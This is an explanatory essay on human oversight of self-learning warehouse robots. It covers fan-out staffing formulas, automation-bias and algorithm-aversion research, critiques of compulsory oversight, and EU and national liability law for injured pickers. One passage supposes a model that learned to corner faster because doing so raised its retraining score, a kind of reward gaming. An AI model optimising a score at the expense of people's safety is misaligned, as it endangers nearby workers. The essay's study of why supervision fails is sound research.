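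Software can also flag individual failures as they happen. *ARMADA* (2025) presents a system for fleets of learning robots. Its failure detector reached nearly 95% accuracy in real-world use and considerably reduced the need for human supervision, but it has little ability to predict failures and is sensitive to unusually long or short phases of a task.

If only one grip in 1,000 fails, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both good and bad grips still raises about 50 false alarms for each real failure. The supervisor would soon learn to dismiss its alarms. The same detector is much more useful when failures are common, as they are while a robot is still learning a task.

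Another approach is to let the robot ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored an outdoor area. While also doing other work, the participants followed the robot on a map, decided whether each alert needed a response, and placed waypoints to guide it out of trouble. The researchers had first let the robot explore alone to find out where its software struggled there. A warehouse could do the same before deciding what to train its supervisors for. But requests for help only cover problems that the robot's software can recognise.

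How well a person can supervise also depends on the kind of machine and the alerts it gives. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared people who monitored ground vehicles with people who monitored aircraft. Those monitoring aircraft had a higher workload and lower situational awareness, meaning they understood less of what was going on around the machine. Alerts that people could feel, with or without visual ones, improved awareness over visual alerts alone and did not add to the workload. Such alerts could help a supervisor who is looking at a jammed gripper.

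Experience helps people judge when to leave a robot alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a 2022 search-and-rescue study that compared robots supervised by experts with fully autonomous teams. The experts helped when they redirected robots to cover more ground or get through difficult terrain. But some of their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse, so stepping in more often does not necessarily make someone a better supervisor.

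All these experiments concern faults or hazards that appear within minutes, so they are only indirect evidence about a change that takes weeks. For such a slow change, the case for measuring rather than watching depends more on the statistics than on the psychology.

### One person and several robots

The employer in the invented warehouse has one supervisor for several robots. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots a person can handle with a figure called fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to set it right:

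Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other ten are running, and the first needs help again just as the supervisor finishes with the last. The "plus one" counts the robot that is receiving help. Some versions of the formula leave it out because they divide the robot's total active time, including the interaction, by the interaction time.

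The result is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no free time and assumes that no two robots need help at once. Real alerts come at random. In the standard queueing model for machine repairs, in which running times and repair times vary randomly around their averages, 11 such robots keep the supervisor busy 84% of the time, and each alert waits 2.1 minutes on average. With five robots, the supervisor is busy 44% of the time and the average wait falls to 28 seconds. If a robot stops safely while it waits, the delay only reduces output, but if it keeps moving, the pickers are at risk until the supervisor responds.

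Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, varies widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood, who introduced the idea, found in experiments with simulated robots that the benefit of adding more robots levelled off at about eight. In the search-and-rescue scenario of *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was only 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot demands, so each robot took up 43% of the person's time with planning and 60% without.

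Learning robots can appear to need very little attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a single robot ran by itself and how much human help it needed while practising four manipulation tasks. In the worst case, it needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds. The paper estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Under the fan-out formula, the same figures would mean that one person could supervise 33 to 118 robots. However, the study did not test several robots at once, and the paper warns that its averages don't cover simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

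Learning undermines the formula's assumptions. An update can change the neglect time overnight, so a staffing plan based on version 8 may be wrong for version 9. Robots running the same new version also tend to fail for the same reason, in the same week and sometimes the same hour, so their alerts bunch together. The interaction time can grow as well, because a better model leaves the person only the unusual cases. If learning raises the neglect time from ten minutes to thirty, but the remaining problems take four minutes each instead of one, the fan-out falls from 11 to 8.5 even though the robots are much more reliable. An employer that responds to fewer alerts by giving the supervisor more robots may be adding them when the supervisor should have fewer.

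Neglect time assumes that someone knows when a robot needs attention. A robot that has slowly become more aggressive at corners may never send an alert, so its measured neglect time looks excellent.

Adding a second person raises the question of who should respond. In the experiment for *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs, one next to a nursing robot and one at a remote screen. When the robot failed, software chose who should interrupt their work to help, based on the failure's urgency and its physical and mental demands. In a warehouse, a similar rule could send a nearby picker to a jam and leave the supervisor at the screen. Changes in the number of machines being supervised may also matter, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) investigates them as a separate cause of workload.

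### Overruling a recommendation

A supervisor also has to judge advice from fleet software, such as a recommendation to reopen an aisle to the robots after pickers have restocked it or to dismiss an alert as a false alarm. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good advice.

In a 2016 experiment on following a faulty robot, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and in some cases made it enter the wrong room and drive in circles before reaching the meeting room. For several participants, the robot stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an exit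 at the back of the building, although the volunteers had come in through a door with exit signs. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers followed the robot however badly it had performed before, and questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

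All 26 participants followed the robot in the main part of the experiment, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 89% or more. But the participants may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot, because few people expect a university to send them into a real fire. The study shows what people do in an unfamiliar building with seconds to decide, and it is weaker evidence about a supervisor who has worked with the same robots for a year.

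More recent work suggests that reliability is not the only source of trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants searched for cubes with a robot and then took a reasoning test in which the robot recommended an answer to each question. They trusted an attentive robot even when it was wrong. Participants received no feedback on their answers or the robot's. Feedback is often missing at work too, where a supervisor who dismisses an alert rarely finds out whether it was real.

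Researchers can measure reliance by what people do rather than what they report in questionnaires. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot that was supposed to throw away a water bottle. They bet money on its success and lost $2 each time they bet on the robot and it failed. Each person saw one of eleven episodes between bets. A manufacturer could use the same method to find out whether its supervisors trust the robot too much or too little after a fault.

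In offices, aversion can be as much of a problem as bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes a 2023 online experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The software graded each applicant's characteristics, and the researchers told the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

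Even when the AI clearly favoured an applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the disadvantage for men, while the generic AI turned it into a disadvantage for women and also led to discrimination against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low reliance on the AI as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The result is still bad for oversight, because even this weak influence passed on the AI's discrimination despite the warning.

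In interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and calls for an integrated system that deals with both human and AI biases.

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people choose between fixed options, as a supervisor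 does when deciding whether to reopen an aisle.

It matters a great deal whether the person or the AI performs better alone. When the AI was better, the two together performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but when the person was better, they performed 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. In one of the experiments, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

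Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 26 October 2026 version of the data covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the agents.

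Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis. In the second, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the link is only a hypothesis because the experiments differ in many other ways. The Machinery Regulation's requirement that a self-evolving machine communicate why it acts may therefore help a robot's supervisor, but can't be relied on to do so. Dividing the work is more promising, since combinations of people and AI in the newer analysis did better when each handled different parts of a task.

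These averages also don't apply directly to safety, because a measure such as accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose software recommends reopening an aisle 10,000 times, and in 100 cases someone is still inside. The supervisor holds back half of those and, by mistake, 3% of the harmless ones. The supervisor makes the system less accurate, raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 347. But the number of times a robot drives into an occupied aisle falls from 100 to 50, while 297 aisles stay closed longer than necessary. This works only if the supervisor can make the machine more cautious but not less cautious.

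### Does compulsory oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green, a US scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, makes the strongest general case against compulsory human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot provide the protection that such policies expect from them. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security that encourages the use of flawed algorithms, and they make the people who sell and choose those algorithms less accountable. Green would require evidence that people can do the oversight before anyone relies on it.

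Green's second argument applies to a manufacturer that lists "supervision by a trained person" as a measure against collisions at blind corners. The risk assessment looks complete, but the robot is still dangerous, as the separation distance shows. Machinery law guards against this better than the policies he studied, because manufacturers must reduce hazards by design before they rely on people. The weak point is the risk that remains after those design measures, which is where Article 14 of the AI Act puts human oversight.

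The Act requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers control only some of its causes, such as the interface and the instructions. Fatigue, workload, training and the working environment depend on the employer. Providers may also treat the requirement as a duty only to warn, and a sentence in the manual is unlikely to change how a tired person behaves. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce the bias.

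They think employers plausibly share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence and training. But Article 26 does not cover AI in robots, and the general safety duties that do apply don't mention automation bias.

It is also hard to prove that a supervisor was biased. One wrong decision rarely shows this, because even an attentive supervisor makes mistakes. If the system recorded the times, an expert could look for patterns, such as a supervisor who closed every alert within two seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is often unclear what the right decision would have been. This objection applies much more to hiring than to robots, because a recording usually shows whether someone was in the aisle.

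They also warn that a provider afraid of being blamed for automation bias might overcorrect by designing a system that encourages people to reject good advice. In a warehouse, that would cause many needless stops, which managers would notice sooner than they would notice a missing safeguard.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, respond to general criticism of human oversight by arguing that the evidence is mixed rather than negative. In some studies operators did find a system's errors, and training that exposes people to errors can make them better at finding them later. The paper's main contribution is a set of four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to act in a way that makes a difference, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation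 and of what to do. They also need self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may lack. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. The first three are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, which matters when a supervisor faces blame for an accident.

The table applies the conditions to a robot fleet.

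| Condition | Preventing a collision | Noticing drift | Overruling a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Missing, because the stop comes too late | Present if the supervisor may withdraw robots | Missing if managers routinely undo the decision |
| Epistemic access | Poor at a blind corner | Good only with measurements over time | Needs information besides the recommendation itself |
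| Self-control | Needs constant attention, which people can't keep up | Easier if checks take a few minutes a day | Weakens under time pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Rarely the problem | At risk if a bonus depends on output | At risk if every override means writing a report |

The conditions also show where the law's measures help. A stop button gives a supervisor causal power and a good screen gives epistemic access, but neither provides time to think or a reason to act. The conflict in the last row could occur in practice, since Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. Having to justify decisions can also make people more attentive, so the effect depends on whether the employer wants to learn from the reports or to find someone to blame.

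Critics can object that a manufacturer still doesn't know how much knowledge is "sufficient" or which intentions are "fitting". Sterz and colleagues regard the vagueness as deliberate, since a fenced robot needs less oversight than one working among pickers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the standard a little more concrete by distinguishing three levels. In a handover, the person takes control. In error detection, the person also has to recognise that the system is wrong. At the most demanding level, synergy, oversight reduces both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention adds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the conditions with findings from work psychology, and argues that interesting and meaningful work makes the right intentions more likely.

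These replies explain when oversight can work, but they don't refute Green, who objects that laws require oversight without checking whether it works. The two positions are compatible if the law requires a test. Laux and Ruschemeier call experimental testing of each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand something so expensive for every high-risk system. As a fallback, they propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. The draft European standard on human oversight partly does this with its clause on testing for automation bias.

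### From the laboratory to the warehouse

The separation distance still applies almost unchanged, because it depends on speeds and braking rather than psychology. Its weakest assumption is that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, since a picker who runs or trips moves faster.

The behavioural results need more careful interpretation. Most participants in the robot experiments dealt with several faults in a short session, while a supervisor may wait months for a serious one. People who expect faults look for them, so the experiments probably overstate how alert a real supervisor is. But participants who are students or first-time users don't know the machine, whereas someone who has worked among the robots for a year may hear that a motor sounds wrong before any alert appears. That experience may go out of date as a learning machine changes. It is hard to tell whether the difference in alertness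 or in experience has the larger effect.

Many of the recent studies are small. An experiment in which 20 people each try both versions of a system has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The average loss in the newer meta-analysis is half that size, so a small study that finds no effect of training or workload is weak evidence that there is none. The meta-analyses are large, but they mostly cover software that gives advice, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

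The biggest difference between experiments and real workplaces is in the incentives. A participant who stops a robot in an experiment loses a few points at worst, while a supervisor who stops a fleet before Christmas has to explain it to a manager. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that keeping the robots running would take priority. This is a reason to expect less intervention at work than in the laboratory, particularly from temporary staff.

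An employer can reduce the uncertainty by testing its own supervisors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats oversight quality as measurable from people's behaviour. In a warehouse, the software could record whether and how quickly a supervisor reacts to faults simulated on the screen. A supervisor who catches 20 simulated faults out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of such faults in the long run, at 95% confidence. The simulated faults must also resemble real ones, including a slow change in cornering speed and not just a flashing red robot. In Germany, a works council would have to agree to such a test first.

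## Who compensates a worker injured when supervision fails?

In Germany, France and most other EU countries, workplace accident insurance pays first, whoever was at fault. It covers treatment and much of the lost pay, but not the whole loss. For the rest, the worker may have a claim against the robot's manufacturer under product liability law and, in some countries, against the employer. EU law harmonises the claim against the manufacturer and leaves accident insurance and the employer's liability to the Member States.

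Suppose the robot in the invented warehouse knocks the picker down and she breaks her hip. Her treatment and rehabilitation cost €45,000, which the insurance covers in full. She also loses €12,000 in pay, of which the insurance replaces €10,500, and a court would award €20,000 for pain and suffering. The insurance therefore bears €55,500 of her €77,000 total loss. The dispute is about whether anyone owes her the remaining €21,500 and whether the insurer can recover what it paid.

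### The employer and the accident insurer

The Framework Directive makes employers responsible for safety at work, but it doesn't specify who pays after an accident. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the Commission argued that the Directive does so indirectly. It asked the Court of Justice to find that the British Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 broke EU law by requiring employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". That limit let an employer defend itself by showing that a further precaution would have cost far too much for the risk it removed.

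The Commission relied on Article 5(4) of the directive, which lets states exclude or limit employers' responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control and for exceptional events. It argued that because states may excuse employers only in those cases, employers must answer for every other accident, even without fault. The Court dismissed the action in June 2007. It held that the directive imposes a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, and that the Commission had not shown why no-fault liability was necessary to achieve the directive's aim. Although the Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, in practice each state chooses its own system.

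Compensation systems differ a lot between member states. The Netherlands has no separate insurance for workplace accidents, so an injured worker sues the employer, which has to prove that it took proper care. Germany and France require employers to finance accident insurance and, in return, restrict lawsuits against them. The two countries differ in how badly an employer must behave before it has to pay more.

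In Germany, the insurer for the employer's industry pays for treatment and rehabilitation, replaces most of the lost pay, and grants a pension if the worker's earning capacity is still at least 20% lower after half a year. The worker's own carelessness doesn't reduce these benefits. She cannot sue her employer or colleagues in the same business for the injury unless they caused the accident intentionally or it happened on the way to or from work. The insurance does not cover pain and suffering, so she receives nothing for it if her employer was negligent, even grossly so. If the employer or a colleague was grossly negligent, the insurer can recover its costs from them, up to the damages they would have owed her if she could sue them.

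French law also pays injured workers through social security without proof of fault and bars ordinary lawsuits against the employer. However, a worker can claim further compensation for her employer's "inexcusable fault" (*faute inexcusable*). Since its asbestos rulings of 2002, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has found this fault where the employer knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the measures needed to protect the worker. This test is closer to serious negligence than to the extreme case the name suggests. The worker then receives a higher pension and damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The social security fund advances the money and recovers it from the employer, which may insure itself against this risk.

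| | Germany | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid without proof of fault | Treatment, rehabilitation, most lost pay, a pension for lasting harm | Treatment, part of lost pay, a lump sum or pension for lasting harm |
| What gives the worker more from the employer's side | Intent, or an accident on the way to or from work | Inexcusable fault |
| Pain and suffering after a negligent staffing decision | No | Yes, if the fault was inexcusable |
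| When the insurer recovers from the employer | Intent or gross negligence | Inexcusable fault |

Defenders of the German immunity point out that the worker gets paid quickly, without suing the company she still works for. But the immunity is a weaker deterrent, because an employer that is careless, but not grossly careless, in understaffing its supervision screens faces little more than higher contributions. The French test puts more pressure on employers but requires more litigation from the worker.

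Temporary workers need separate rules because they work under two companies. In Germany, a warehouse that hires a picker from an agency shares the employer's immunity. In France, the picker claims against the agency, which can recover from the warehouse if the warehouse was at fault. French law also presumes inexcusable fault if a temporary worker has an accident in a job with particular risks and did not receive the reinforced safety training the job requires.

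### The claim against the manufacturer

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets an injured person claim against the robot's maker without proving fault. The person must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a picker who develops an anxiety disorder after a robot pins her against a rack can claim even if she has no physical injury. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, so the employer cannot claim under it for bent shelving. Article 5 also lets an insurer that has taken over the worker's claim sue in her place.

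#### Old robots, new robots and late states

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Article 2 originally said "after 9 December", while Article 21 kept the old rules only for products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a robot sold that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May 2026 by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

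As of 4 December 2026, every robot on the EU market therefore still falls under the 1985 product liability directive (85/374/EEC) and will normally remain under it for as long as it is in use. Liability under this directive is also strict, but the manufacturer can avoid it by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the robot into circulation. The directive has no rules on disclosure of evidence, and it is unclear whether software supplied separately counts as a product.

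Under recital 40 of the new directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market or put into service when the modification is made, even if the cause is a software update or the continuous learning of an AI system. A robot from 2025 that is substantially modified in 2028 should therefore fall under the directive. For smaller updates, a lawyer could argue that a software version that reached the market in 2027 is itself a product. The directive treats software as a product, but it also treats updates as components of the machine they run on, so the argument may fail.

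Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least four of the 27 have done so. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, when twelve others had drafts, according to law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Swedish parliament planned to vote on 25 November on an act that would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government still promised to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

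A member state that transposes the directive late harms workers whose accidents involve new robots. Because directives don't bind private manufacturers directly, courts there will apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. If that is not enough, an injured worker may have a claim for damages against the state, but this is a slow way to get compensation.

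#### Software that learns

Under the new Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes the robot defective, the injured worker can sue the robot's maker, the model supplier, or both. Each is liable to the worker for the full amount, and they divide it between themselves.

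A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Learned behaviour that does not make a robot less safe, such as taking a longer route, is not a defect. But if the behaviour is dangerous, the manufacturer cannot defend it by showing that nobody programmed it.

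According to Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the foreseeable use of a machine includes use by someone who isn't concentrating. A manual that tells the supervisor to watch every robot at every corner therefore doesn't protect a manufacturer whose robot is dangerous when the supervisor looks away.

#### Control after the sale

The manufacturer can still argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause is software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or authorises someone else to supply them. If a picking robot downloads a new model every month, the manufacturer therefore remains responsible for the robot's software as long as it can supply new versions.

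The development risk defence excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The relevant period now includes the time during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a weakness that researchers discover in 2029 can count against a manufacturer that still supplies updates in 2030. Member states may abolish this defence, and Finland has long excluded it, while Germany keeps it for most products (Reed Smith's survey).

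Under the directive, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, and only a substantial modification starts a new period. This limit suits learning machines badly. If a bad update causes a robot to injure a warehouse worker in the robot's eleventh year, the worker may have no claim under the directive, even if the manufacturer wrote the update a week earlier.

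#### Evidence and presumptions

Few injured pickers can prove what happened inside a robot's neural network. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents the defendant must compile from information it already has, such as a table of near misses by software version. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The Machinery Regulation does not give her this way to obtain the robot's records.

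The German act goes further by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, as A&O Shearman explains. The picker's employer is also a third party in her lawsuit against the manufacturer, so a Leipzig court should be able to order the warehouse to hand over its staffing plan and alarm history, even though she cannot sue the warehouse for her injury.

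Three situations lead the court to presume that the product was defective:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should have disclosed;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that protects against this kind of harm, which includes missing logs that the law requires;
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use, such as an arm that swings out while the robot is parked.

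Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Suppose an expert puts the probability that the detector missed the injured worker at 60%. She would lose under the normal German standard, because the court has to be convinced, but she could win with the presumption. The manufacturer can rebut it, for example with a recording that shows the detector marking her position correctly. Swedish and Finnish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

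#### The worker's own fault

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. If the picker climbs over a barrier into an aisle reserved for robots, her damages may fall. Kneeling to pick up a dropped item is normal behaviour in a warehouse and should not reduce them. The supervisor's mistakes don't count against her either, because a claimant answers only for herself and for people for whom she is responsible. Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the accident doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

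### One accident, three causes

Suppose the robot reached the market in spring 2027, in a state that has transposed the directive. The cause of the accident determines who pays the picker's remaining €21,500 and who ultimately bears the insurer's €55,500.

| Cause | Who owes the picker the rest | What she must prove | Who can recover from whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector was defective at sale | Manufacturer and model supplier | Defect, damage and link, if necessary with a presumption | Insurer from both; manufacturer from supplier |
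| The robot learned a fault after an update | The same, if the software was within the manufacturer's control | That the new behaviour was unsafe and injured her | The same |
| An overloaded supervisor ignored an alarm | Germany: nobody. France: the fund | France: the employer should have known of the danger and did too little | Germany: insurer from employer, after gross negligence. France: fund from employer |

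#### A detector that was defective at sale

The frozen person detector was trained on too few images of people in reflective rain capes, and the picker was wearing one. The manufacturer may answer that no detector is perfect and that this one misses only one person in 10,000. Whether that is good enough depends on what safety the public may expect, which no court has yet decided for a trained detector. In the picker's favour, the court must consider a product's failure to prevent harm if that is its purpose, as it is for a separately sold detector. She can also direct her claim at the whole robot, arguing that one that relies on a single fallible model, without a fixed scanner as backup, is less safe than people may expect.

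The development risk defence would probably fail, because a test with a shop-bought cape would have revealed the problem. The model supplier's remaining defence is that the defect is due to the robot's design or to the manufacturer's instructions, such as an instruction to make the detector less sensitive so that the robots stop less often.

After paying compensation, the manufacturer can seek recourse from the supplier under national law and their contract. If the supplier was a small firm when it placed the software on the market, the contract may waive that recourse. The waiver does not affect the picker's own claim against the supplier.

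#### A fault learned after an update

The robot was safe when sold, but version 9 takes corners faster because faster cornering improved the model's score during retraining. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could have argued that the defect did not exist at the time of sale. That argument fails under the new directive because the update was software within the manufacturer's control. It also fails if the faster cornering resulted from the model's learning on the warehouse floor.

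This can be the easiest case to prove, because the picker can compare the machine's behaviour before and after the update. If version 8 rounded the corner at 0.5 metres per second and version 9 at 1.1, she hardly needs to explain how the model works. The manufacturer's later release of a safer version 10 is of limited help to her, since under Article 7(3) a better update does not by itself make the previous version defective.

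The answer changes if the employer's technicians retrain the robots without the manufacturer's consent. The retraining is then outside the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the retraining caused the fault. The employer counts as the manufacturer only if the retraining is a substantial modification. It is quite possible that it is not, because the directive borrows the Machinery Regulation's threshold, which is met only if the change also makes certain new protective measures necessary. In that case, the picker may have no product claim against anyone. Her best remaining argument is that the original robot was defective because it allowed unsafe retraining that the manufacturer should have foreseen.

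If the employer counts as the manufacturer, its liability under the directive conflicts with its immunity under German accident insurance law. The same conflict arises for a retailer that builds robots for its own use, because the new definition of a manufacturer includes it. Under Article 15, national law may not limit or exclude liability to the injured person, but recital 11 leaves insurance schemes outside the directive. German courts will probably want to preserve the immunity, reasoning that the insurance replaces the employer's liability. But recital 11 protects the payment of benefits and does not mention immunity, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

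#### A supervisor with too many robots

In the third version, the robot's checks raised an alarm about weak brakes, and the supervisor closed the alarm without reading it. The manufacturer's instructions allowed one person to supervise up to six robots, but the employer had assigned her fourteen.

The picker's lawyer should still examine the robot first. A robot that detects weak brakes and keeps driving until a person reacts may well be defective, given recital 31. The same may be true of a fleet program that stores the limit of six but accepts fourteen. If the manufacturer did all that people could expect, for instance by having the robot slow to walking pace after the alarm, the accident is the employer's responsibility.

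In Leipzig, the picker then receives only €55,500 in benefits. The insurer can recover its costs from the company if a managing director or other representative of the company acted with gross negligence. One bad estimate of the workload would not be enough, but the insurer would have a stronger case if a director had read the limit of six, seen the weekly count of unread alarms and still doubled the fleet before Christmas.

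In Lyon, the same picker could claim inexcusable fault. The instructions alone are almost enough to prove that the employer should have known of the danger. If the picker or a staff representative on the works council reported this risk before the accident, French law treats the fault as established. A report by the supervisor does not have this effect unless the supervisor is also such a representative, but it is strong evidence of what the employer knew. If the fault is established, the fund would pay the picker more and recover the money from the employer. The employer's insurance does not settle whether the supervisor is personally responsible for closing the alarm.

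#### When the causes combine

Accidents often have more than one cause. Suppose a court attributes 60% of the picker's accident to the detector and 40% to the overloaded supervision. In principle she could claim the whole €21,500 from the manufacturer, which would then recover €8,600 from the employer. In Germany the employer is immune, so the courts normally reduce the claim against the manufacturer to the manufacturer's own share. She would get €12,900, and the insurer could recover €33,300 of its €55,500.

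It is doubtful whether Germany can continue that practice. Article 13(1) bars reducing the manufacturer's liability because of a third party but leaves national law on recourse unaffected, and the German rule can be described as either a reduction of liability or a rule on recourse. In France, a third party such as the manufacturer generally owes the worker all of her uncompensated loss and has no recourse against the employer unless the employer acted intentionally. A manufacturer there therefore bears part of the cost of bad supervision and has good reason to ask before the sale how many robots each person will watch.

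### The proposals the EU abandoned

The present rules are much narrower than the debate that preceded them. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission for civil law rules on robots. According to Mahler, Parliament questioned whether the law could keep classifying increasingly autonomous robots as mere tools, and saw this as a liability problem.

In its resolution, Parliament proposed that once the responsible people were known, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they had given the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The more the robot could learn and the longer it had been trained, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Parliament also wanted courts to distinguish skills someone had taught the robot from those it had acquired by itself, and insisted that for the time being a human had to be responsible.

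The idea makes sense for a technician who shows a robot arm how to pass a blade to a colleague. It is harder to apply to the picking robots, because the model supplier sets the scoring rule, the manufacturer selects the data, and the pickers generate that data by walking past. Longer training also often makes a robot safer, so a rule that assigns more responsibility for longer training could penalise careful developers. The new directive instead bases responsibility on control over the software, which is easier to prove.

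Parliament's other idea drew far more attention. The resolution asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Advocates wanted victims to have a single defendant even when nobody could trace the fault to a programmer, a manufacturer or a user. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018 that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. A robot also owns nothing, so a victim could recover from it only what others had paid into its account, and the companies behind it could treat that sum as the limit of their own liability. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim just as well without making the robot a legal person.

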